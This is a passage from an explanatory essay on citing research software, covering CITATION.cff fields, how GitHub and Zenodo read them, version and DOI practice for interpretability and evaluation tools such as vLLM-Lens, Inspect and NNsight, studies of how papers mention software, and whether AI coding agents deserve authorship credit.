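type: software
authors:
  - family-names: Okafor
    given-names: Ines
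  - name: The LayerLog contributors
version: 0.4.2
date-released: "2026-11-09"
doi: 10.0000/example.8127
license: MIT
```

The format has 21 fields, which Druskat, Spaaks and colleagues, in *Guide to Citation File Format schema version 1.2.0*, describe in full:

| Field | Required | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `cff-version` | Yes | The version of the file format, not of the program |
| `message` | Yes | A sentence telling people what to do with the file |
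| `title` | Yes | The program's name |
| `authors` | Yes | People, organisations or both |
| `version` | No | The release number |
| `date-released` | No | The release date |
| `commit` | No | The commit hash |
| `doi` | No | One DOI, for the release or for all versions |
| `identifiers` | No | Several DOIs, SWHIDs or addresses, each with a description |
| `repository-code`, `repository-artifact`, `repository`, `url` | No | Addresses of the source code, the packaged program, another archive and the project's website |
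| `license`, `license-url` | No | The standard code for a licence, or the address of an unusual one |
| `type` | No | `software`, which is the default, or `dataset` |
| `abstract`, `keywords`, `contact` | No | A description, search terms and someone to ask |
| `references` | No | Works that the program builds on, including other programs |
| `preferred-citation` | No | Another work, usually a paper, to cite instead of the program |

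None of the four required fields gives the program's version, so a valid file can still produce a citation without one.

GitHub adds a "Cite this repository" link to any project with a CITATION.cff file. The link gives a formatted reference and a BibTeX entry, the format many researchers use to store references for LaTeX papers. GitHub reads the copy of the file on the default branch, and that copy usually describes the newest release, so someone who ran an older version should open the file at that version's tag.

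The `preferred-citation` field makes GitHub cite another work, such as a paper, instead of the program. GitHub's *About CITATION files* gives an example for version 2.0.4 of a program from 2017. GitHub produces an `@software` BibTeX entry that includes the version, but when the field is added, it produces an `@article` entry for a 2021 paper without the version number.

Zenodo uses CITATION.cff to describe releases that it archives from GitHub, but it reads only some of the fields. Its help page *CITATION.cff file* lists the format version, title, version, licence, type, abstract, message, authors and keywords, but not `preferred-citation`, `references` or `identifiers`. If the repository also contains .zenodo.json, Zenodo ignores CITATION.cff. Developers who keep both files have to update the version in each.

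Zenodo's automatic GitHub integration issues a release's DOI only after archiving the release, so the archived CITATION.cff can't include that DOI. Broekgaarden and colleagues suggest putting the concept DOI in the file as a partial fix. Developers can also reserve the release's DOI in advance, which tools such as Codefair do for them.

Developers can't reserve a commit hash or SWHID in advance. The hash depends on every file in the commit, including CITATION.cff, so adding the hash to that file would change the hash. Developers can instead put it on the release page or in a later version of the file.

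### A citation for vLLM-Lens 1.1.0

The package page for vLLM-Lens has no DOI and doesn't suggest a citation. For such cases, Broekgaarden and colleagues say to build a reference from four elements: who, when, what and where. The result could look like this:

```
@software{vllm_lens_1_1_0,
  author    = {Cooney, Alan},
  title     = {{vLLM-Lens}},
  version   = {1.1.0},
  publisher = {Python Package Index},
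  note      = {GitHub: UKGovernmentBEIS/vllm-lens, tag v1.1.0.
               swh:1:rev:c6b3ab29ad16742b7c2a49b211f17fb93cd61f1c.
               Accessed 5 December 2026}
}
```

*vLLM-Lens* names Alan Cooney as the developer and credits Sid Black with the original idea for part of the design. Broekgaarden and colleagues count design as a contribution that can justify authorship, but they leave the decision to each project. A citation of the program should therefore list Cooney alone until the developers publish an author list.

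The SWHID is `swh:1:rev:` followed by the commit hash from the package page. This works because SWHIDs are currently compatible with Git's hashes, according to Software Heritage's documentation. Creating the identifier doesn't archive the code, though. Anyone can use Software Heritage's "Save Code Now" form to ask it to save a public repository, and a researcher who cites vLLM-Lens should do this if the archive doesn't already have the commit.

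The researcher could instead upload a copy to Zenodo to get a DOI, but the developers might later register their own. Smith and colleagues warn that two identifiers for the same version can split the credit. A SWHID avoids this risk because everyone who calculates it for the same commit gets the same result.

The package page also gives SHA-256 hashes for the two downloadable files. The hash of the source archive begins 2f24275a, and that of the ready-to-install package begins 30ebc333. The hashes differ because the files differ, even though both come from the same commit. They are useful for checking a download and belong in a lock file, but they would clutter the reference list.

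The entry still lacks a DOI and a release date. Broekgaarden and colleagues allow an access date when the release date is unknown, but the release date is better, and the package index's release history is the place to look for it. The entry could also have a `url` field with the address of the version 1.1.0 page.

Some bibliography styles don't recognise `@software`, and both guides suggest `@misc` for those. The standard BibTeX styles ignore the `version` field in `@misc` entries, so a researcher who uses one of these styles should put the version number in the title and check that it appears in the finished PDF.

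### The program, its paper or both

Researchers should cite the programs they use. According to Smith and colleagues, they should also cite a paper about a program if the paper contains results that matter to their work, and usually if the developers ask them to.

A researcher who collects activations with vLLM-Lens 1.1.0 cites that release. If she chose vLLM-Lens because it was 8.1 times faster than Transformers, she also cites the *vLLM-Lens* announcement, which reports the benchmark. Someone who writes about that benchmark without running the program needs to cite only the announcement.

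Van-Lane and colleagues object to citing only a program's paper because this leaves out everyone who joined the project after the paper appeared and doesn't tell readers which version to install. Both objections apply to vLLM, whose developers ask users in the README to cite a 2023 conference paper and don't mention a version there. The advantage of citing the paper is that citation databases count papers reliably, and these counts matter for academic jobs.

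The sources differ on what to cite when developers prefer a paper to the software itself. The `preferred-citation` field names a work to cite instead of the software, and Druskat and colleagues warn that using it may violate the importance principle. Van-Lane and colleagues say that researchers should in principle follow developers' preferences, but want citation tools to offer a standard software reference as an alternative. Smith and colleagues recommend citing both the paper and the software. Citing both is best for vLLM, because it gives the developers the citation they asked for while telling readers which version was used.

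Citing the version separately from the paper makes the reference list longer, which can be a problem if a journal limits the number of references. Smith and colleagues think publishers should change these limits. Until they do, a researcher with room for only one reference to a tool can cite the paper and give the version in the text.

### Which dependencies to cite

vLLM-Lens depends on vLLM, which depends on PyTorch, which depends on dozens of other packages. In 2016, Smith and colleagues discussed a related case, in which one program is derived from another. They compared it to ordinary research, where each paper cites what it directly builds on and leaves the earlier links to those sources.

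The 2026 guides go a little further and recommend citing the main packages the researcher used directly, plus any underlying package that played a "distinctive or dominant role" in the results. In an example from Broekgaarden and colleagues, a study that simulates pairs of stars needs to cite the simulation program and the astronomy library whose calculations shape the results. It needs to cite two general mathematics libraries only if a particular routine was central to the analysis.

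For a study that runs lie-detection probes with vLLM-Lens inside Inspect, the same reasoning gives this list:

| Software | Cite it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | Yes | It collected the activations |
| Inspect | Yes | It ran the evaluation and scored the answers |
| vLLM | Yes | It ran the model and determined most of the speed |
| PyTorch | Optional | The other programs use it, but the researcher may never call it directly |
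| Operating system and compiler | No | General infrastructure |

Broekgaarden and colleagues also suggest considering whether a program has a DOI or a stated preferred citation. vLLM-Lens has neither, which would count against citing it. But the lack of both is a poor reason to leave out software that produced the results, and neither is necessary, since they also explain how to build a citation from scratch. When in doubt, they recommend citing the program.

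The guides also differ on the versions of dependencies. Van-Lane and colleagues say these don't need to be in the reference list, because a file that records the whole software environment is a better place for them, and asking for both might discourage people from citing dependencies at all. Broekgaarden and colleagues' guide ends with a check that every program in the list has version information. For most studies the environment file is enough, but a study that reports speeds should also give the version of vLLM in the reference, since a different version could change the result.

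### When the preferred citation is incomplete

Inspect's CITATION.cff file shows why researchers should check a suggested citation before copying it. The copy of the file in Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, an entry in an index of open-source software, has no version or DOI and gives a release date of 10 May 2024. The developers had published 128 versions by the time Ecosyste.ms made that copy. UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) gives a release date of 26 September 2026. GitHub would use a CITATION.cff file like the one Ecosyste.ms copied to produce a citation dated 2024 for any of these versions.

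Broekgaarden and colleagues advise researchers to cite software as its maintainers ask, but to add anything missing, such as the version or a Zenodo DOI. For Inspect, adding the DOI would be a mistake because it doesn't lead to an archived copy of the program. Zenodo's record for *Inspect AI* (2024) is labeled "Software" and "v1", but its only file is an 84-kilobyte white paper, and it links to the GitHub repository for the code.

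A better reference keeps the title and author from the developers' file and corrects the rest:

UK AI Security Institute (2026). *Inspect AI: Framework for Large Language Model Evaluations* (Version 0.3.271) [Computer software]. Python Package Index, package inspect-ai.

A researcher who finds that a suggested citation has a dead link or names the wrong work can also report the error to the maintainers, who may not have looked at the file since they wrote it.

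### Where versions belong in a paper

The reference list should include the version of each program that the researcher used directly. Smith and colleagues also want citation styles to label these entries as software, so that readers don't mistake them for papers.

Some journals also ask for a software section or an availability statement. An availability statement tells readers where the code is and whether there are conditions on access. Broekgaarden and colleagues stress that it doesn't replace a citation. The full list of dependencies and their versions belongs in a file in the paper's own code repository, which also needs a fixed version.

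If nobody recorded the version, Broekgaarden and colleagues recommend giving the approximate date of use and the repository's address. This is better than no citation, but it is too vague for a timing claim.

A citation of an AI model needs more than a version number. Van-Lane and colleagues point out that a company can withdraw a model or change it without changing its name, so readers learn less from a model's name than from a citation of an archived program. They suggest a separate, voluntary statement explaining which models the researchers used and for what purpose. For a model with public weights, researchers can give the exact revision, as in the LayerLog form.

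A timing claim should also have both programs' version numbers in the sentence that makes it, because people quote such sentences without their references.

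## Who gets credit, and what papers do in practice

Most papers fall well short of the citation guides. For more than a decade, researchers have studied how authors name software, mainly in biology and medicine. They haven't counted AI safety papers separately, but safety tools and the papers that use them have many of the same gaps.

### How often papers cite software

Howison and Bullard (2016) examined a stratified sample of 90 biology articles in an early count that is still a common reference point. According to the summary by Mockus (2026) in *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software*, only 65% of the articles mentioned any software, and 31% to 43% of the 286 mentions were formal citations. With so few mentions, sampling error would produce about that range.

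| Howison and Bullard's result | Share |
|---|---|
| Mentions that cite a publication | 39% |
| Mentions in the style used for laboratory instruments | 19% |
| Wholly informal mentions | 43% |
| Software that readers could find at all | 86% |
| Cases with some version information | 28% |
| Cases where readers could find the specific version | 5% |
| Programs whose developers request a citation | 18% |

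The version figures matter most for timing claims. Even when authors gave some version information, readers usually couldn't get that version.

Van-Lane and colleagues report that larger studies found even lower rates of formal citation, at 16% to 25% of mentions. They add that these rates probably overstate how often software gets credit, because nobody can count software that a paper used but never named. In 2011, Howison and Herbsleb looked for such software in 28 interviews about the programs behind three papers. They found essential programs that researchers used routinely and never cited, including a software collection that served more than 140 laboratories.

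A formal citation doesn't always lead to the software either. Mockus reports that when Schindler and colleagues followed formal citations to their targets in 2023, only 22.3% cited the software directly, while 69.6% cited an article about it. About two-thirds of the direct citations identified the code, or roughly 15% of all formal citations. Van-Lane and colleagues, drawing on other counts, put the share citing articles at 84% to 89%. The studies may have sorted citations differently, but direct citation is the exception in all of them.

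Schindler and colleagues found that Semantic Scholar, a large index of papers, dropped 22.9% of direct software references and gave wrong details for about 16% of those it kept. A developer who asks users to cite the software itself may therefore get less visible credit than one who asks them to cite a paper.

Popular programs can also lose credit when papers cite them in many different ways. Li, Chen and Yan (2018) found that papers cited lme4, a statistics package, through more than ten different works and in over 100 inconsistent forms. Counting citations to only one of those works would capture about half the total.

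### Why a mention is weak evidence of use

Since formal citations miss so much, other researchers count software mentions. The largest collection that recent studies draw on is the CZ Software Mentions Dataset from 2022. Its creators trained a language model to recognise software names and ran it on about 20 million articles, mostly biomedical. They then grouped the 1.12 million different strings it found into 97,600 programs.

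The model recognises names well, but matching a name to the right program is much harder. According to Mockus, the creators linked only about one mention in six to a code repository, by looking for exactly the same name on GitHub. In 2024, Druskat, who also co-wrote the guide to CITATION.cff, checked samples by hand with other colleagues:

- Between 23% and 46% of the sampled mentions weren't software.
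- Of the automatic repository links, 65.4% pointed to the wrong software.
- Only 20.5% of the mentions that could have had a link had one.

If the same error rate applies to that last group, about 7 of every 100 linkable mentions have a correct link. Druskat and his colleagues concluded that researchers can't use such data to study the licence, history or development of the software that papers mention.

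Even a correctly identified mention of software may not mean that the researchers used it. In their related work section, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name at least ten systems that they don't report running, including vLLM and Penzai. One of them, Garçon, is an internal Anthropic tool that outsiders can't install. A program that counts every mention as use would credit these systems along with the libraries that the researchers timed.

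Mentions are even weaker evidence of which version was used. Authors often leave the version out, and when they give a number, it may belong to the program's file format, its documentation or another program in the same sentence. Even a correct version number doesn't identify the code if the link leads to the wrong repository.

Mentions can still be good enough for comparing whole disciplines. In *The software space of science*, Wu and Murray (2026) used 1.3 million papers from 2004 to 2021 to map which fields rely on which of 520 tools. They treat mentions as a sign of use, but acknowledge that the data are noisy and that it is often unclear whether a paper used a tool or only referred to it in passing.

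Their main measure divides a tool's share of all software mentions in one field by its share across science. A tool with 2% of the mentions in genetics and 0.5% overall would score 4. If a quarter of its mentions in every field were false, removing them would lower both shares by about a quarter and hardly change the score. But false mentions that cluster in one field would make the tool look like a speciality of that field.

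A tool needed roughly 990 mentions to be included in the map. That rule removes a lot of noise, but also most young or specialised programs. TransformerLens dates from 2022, which is too late for it to appear in the data.

Mockus tried to link papers to software, starting from 18,247 science repositories. He tested his method on 65 cases in which people had already identified the software in a paper, and it linked none of them. He therefore ranked programs by how many other projects build on them, which measures their importance to other software and only indirectly their importance to science.

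Mockus also asked whether papers cite widely reused programs more often. The correlation was 0.05 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) for only 137 repositories matched to papers that name them, and 0.13 for 1,067 repositories matched using the DOIs that developers list in them. He says the result "flips sign", but both estimates are positive. The first is compatible with no relationship, while the second is not. He rightly draws no firm conclusion from either.

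### What safety tools ask users to cite

Developers can make their tools easier to cite by providing a reference for users to copy. The table lists the citation requests for seven tools that safety researchers use. SAELens is a library for training and studying sparse autoencoders, and mlxterp is an interpretability library for Apple's MLX framework.

| Tool | Work to cite | Named authors | Version given | DOI given |
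|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | The program, 2022 | Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom | No | No |
| SAELens | The program, 2024 | Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin | No | No |
| NNsight | A preprint, 2024 | 20 people | No | No |
| pyvene | A conference paper, 2024 | Eight people | No | No |
| Inspect | The program, 2024 | UK AI Security Institute | No | No |
| mlxterp | The program, 2025 | Sigurd Schacht | 0.1.0 | No |
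| vLLM-Lens | No request | None, though the package page credits Alan Cooney and Sid Black | | |

Four of the six citation requests are for the program itself, a much higher share than in the biology studies, though users may ignore them. Only one request includes a version, and none includes a DOI. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) has a DOI but gives a web address instead.

Some of the missing version numbers may be deliberate. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) was released on 20 May, and version 0.3.271 followed on 26 September. If the institute skipped no numbers, it published 47 releases in 129 days, or one every 2.7 days. A version number in the suggested citation would soon be out of date unless the release process updated it automatically.

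A fixed version number can also mislead. *mlxterp* (Schacht, 2025) gives users a complete reference with version 0.1.0. This is correct for anyone who ran that release, but a user of a later one who copies the text without checking will cite the wrong code. Developers could avoid both problems by leaving a placeholder, such as "version: the release you ran".

The requests can also conflict. On the *nnsight* package page, the developers ask users to cite the 2024 preprint. On the website of NDIF, the project's remote computing service, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ask for the 2025 conference version. Schacht suggests a third form, which cites NNsight as a program under another title. Anyone counting NNsight's citations has to find and combine all three, as with lme4.

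### Four timed libraries, no version numbers

The NNsight paper is a good test of citation practice because it compares the speed of four libraries, and their versions could affect its main results. Its reference for baukit, one of the four, gives the name David Bau, the title "Baukit", the year 2022 and a GitHub address. The reference for TransformerLens has the same elements. For pyvene, the researchers cite the conference paper.

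Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues don't give the version of NNsight, the three rival libraries, PyTorch or Transformers anywhere in the paper. They do name the GPU and processor for each of two test machines, and they report CUDA 12.3 for the library comparison and CUDA 12.5 for a test against another remote service. In their reproducibility statement, they link to the project's two repositories and say all relevant experiment code is available there, but they don't identify a commit. Even if a file there lists the versions, readers have to guess which commit to open.

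The 2022 date in the baukit reference doesn't show which version the researchers used. Their tests included Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, so they ran baukit about two years after that date and may have used newer code. If baukit had no numbered releases, a commit hash would have identified the code.

Bau also co-wrote the NNsight paper, so unfamiliarity with baukit can't explain the short reference. The researchers put every library in the reference list and credited its developers, which is more than most of the biology papers did. They probably followed their field's normal practice, and nobody in review made them add versions.

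The paper's general conclusion, that the libraries are comparable in speed, doesn't depend heavily on exact versions, but the exceptions do. For example, TransformerLens took 2.8 times as long as NNsight to patch activations in GPT2-XL. Someone who repeats the test today and finds no difference won't know whether a newer release fixed the problem. NNsight has changed too. The paper's examples load a model with a class called `LanguageModel`, while the package page for version 0.8.4 uses `TransformersModel`.

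### A paper or the program

Databases count citations of papers more reliably than citations of software, so developers often ask users to cite a paper. A developer who needs a job next year can't wait for the databases to improve. A paper can also explain why the program works as it does, which a version number can't do.

The usual objection to citing a paper is that its author list is fixed. For NNsight, the list also depends on which version of the paper users cite. Both versions have 20 authors, but the preprint reference on the package page lists Sumeet Multani instead of Dmitrii Troitskii, who is on the conference paper. Users who copy the package page's reference for a November 2026 release therefore leave out Troitskii.

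Citing the program directly lets its developers update the author list, as SAELens's did. In the citation request for *SAELens* 3.0.0, Bloom and Chanin (2024), the two maintainers at the time, named themselves as the authors. By version 6, the documentation also named Tigges and Duong, but the year and title stayed the same. Two papers can now cite "SAELens (2024)" with different authors, and without a version number readers can't tell whether one of them made a mistake.

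A direct software citation can also go out of date if developers don't update it. TransformerLens has no paper, and its requested citation still names only Nanda and Bloom and gives the year 2022, although Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson maintain the library and it is now in its third major version.

Citing both, as with vLLM, remains the fairest choice, provided that the developers revise the program's author list for each release.

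### Institutions and individuals

The UK government's GitHub account hosts both Inspect and vLLM-Lens. Inspect's citation file lists the institute as the sole author, while the vLLM-Lens package page credits two individuals.

Naming an institution as the author suits a program with many contributors and frequent releases. Nobody has to decide whom to list or in what order, and the author field doesn't change when someone leaves. Readers can also see which organisation is responsible for the program, which matters if a government uses the results.

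Citing Inspect under the institute's name disadvantages the people who wrote the code. Van-Lane and colleagues note that developers are often in junior positions and that citations can help them get funding and jobs. An employee who leaves the institute can't point to a citation of Inspect with their name on it, and outside contributors get no credit from a citation that names an organisation they don't work for. The project history records who changed what, but a hiring committee is unlikely to read it.

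Institutional names also change. The institute was called the AI Safety Institute when it released Inspect in May 2024 and took its present name in 2025. Ecosyste.ms lists the owner of the GitHub account as the Department of Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the government broke up in 2023.

A CITATION.cff file can list both individual developers and an institution. The institute could list Inspect's main developers and itself, as long as it keeps the names up to date.

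### Forum posts and the Journal of Open Source Software

Some developers describe a tool only in a forum post. A post is quick to publish, readers can question a benchmark in public, and the developer can correct it the same day. Posts are also a normal place to publish safety research. TransformerLens's developers list eight examples of research that used the library, and two are blog or forum posts.

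But a post makes a poor permanent record. Its author can change a speed claim after others have cited it, the site may close, and citation databases may not count it. The CZ collection comes from PubMed Central and publishers, so it would miss posts that announce a tool and posts that use it. Anyone who repeats a claim from a post should give the post's date and preferably link to an archived copy.

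Developers can publish a short paper describing their open-source program, instead of a full research article, in the Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS). Volunteer reviewers install the program and use a public checklist to review its licence, documentation, tests and main functions. They also record whether they have confirmed any performance claims. Before publication, the developers archive the reviewed release, which gives the program its own DOI, separate from the paper's.

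Wu and Murray describe such papers as citable proxies for the software. Van-Lane and colleagues see JOSS's open review as a model for a volunteer network that would help journals check software citations. For a safety tool, the review could be more useful than the paper, because a reviewer who tries to confirm a claim like "8 times faster" will soon notice if the developers left out the batch size or the version of the library they compared against.

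One successful run on a reviewer's computer is weak evidence for a precise speedup, and many reviewers won't have four H100s. The review also covers only one release, so researchers still need to cite the release they ran.

### When AI writes the code

Coding agents make it harder to tell who deserves credit for a program. Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of these agents. According to Mockus, agents made over 320,000 commits a month by April 2026. In projects that used agents, the agents' share of commits (excluding those by ordinary bots) rose from 1.6% to 6.7% in one quarter.

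Author names are a poor guide to which commits were made with a coding agent. In an earlier snapshot, the researchers found 850,157 commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but they would have found only 28,154 of them (3.3%) by looking only for the agent's own accounts. Dividing credit by counting commits will therefore give people credit for a lot of code that an agent wrote.

The best argument for naming the AI as an author is that, if an agent wrote most of a library, listing only three people may exaggerate their skill and hide a fact users would want to know. A safety researcher who knew this might reasonably inspect the code more closely before trusting the activations it produces.

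The publishers that Van-Lane and colleagues reviewed all bar AI systems from authorship, because authors must take responsibility for the work. An agent can't answer a bug report two years later or withdraw a false speed claim. Lines of code also aren't a good measure of authorship, since design and testing can matter more. These are good reasons to list only humans as authors, but they don't justify leaving the agent out of the paper.

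Disclosure can record what the author list leaves out. In its 2026 submission instructions, JOSS asks authors to disclose any generative AI they used for the software, documentation or paper. Those who used it must also explain how they used it and how they checked the output. JOSS allows AI-written code but holds people responsible for it.

For software outside JOSS, developers have no standard place to put this information. Van-Lane and colleagues note that CITATION.cff has no fields for the model's state, its settings or the origin of its training data. In the voluntary statement they propose, authors take responsibility for the result and may answer "unknown". That option is sensible because AI companies often don't reveal what they trained a model on, and requiring an answer would tempt people to guess.

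A software citation can also become inaccurate when a coding agent edits the code. The vLLM-Lens developers expect that agents can easily modify the source for users who need extra features. A researcher who has an agent do this is no longer running version 1.1.0, so the paper should cite 1.1.0 as the starting point and link to an archived copy of the modified code, especially if it reports timings for that code.
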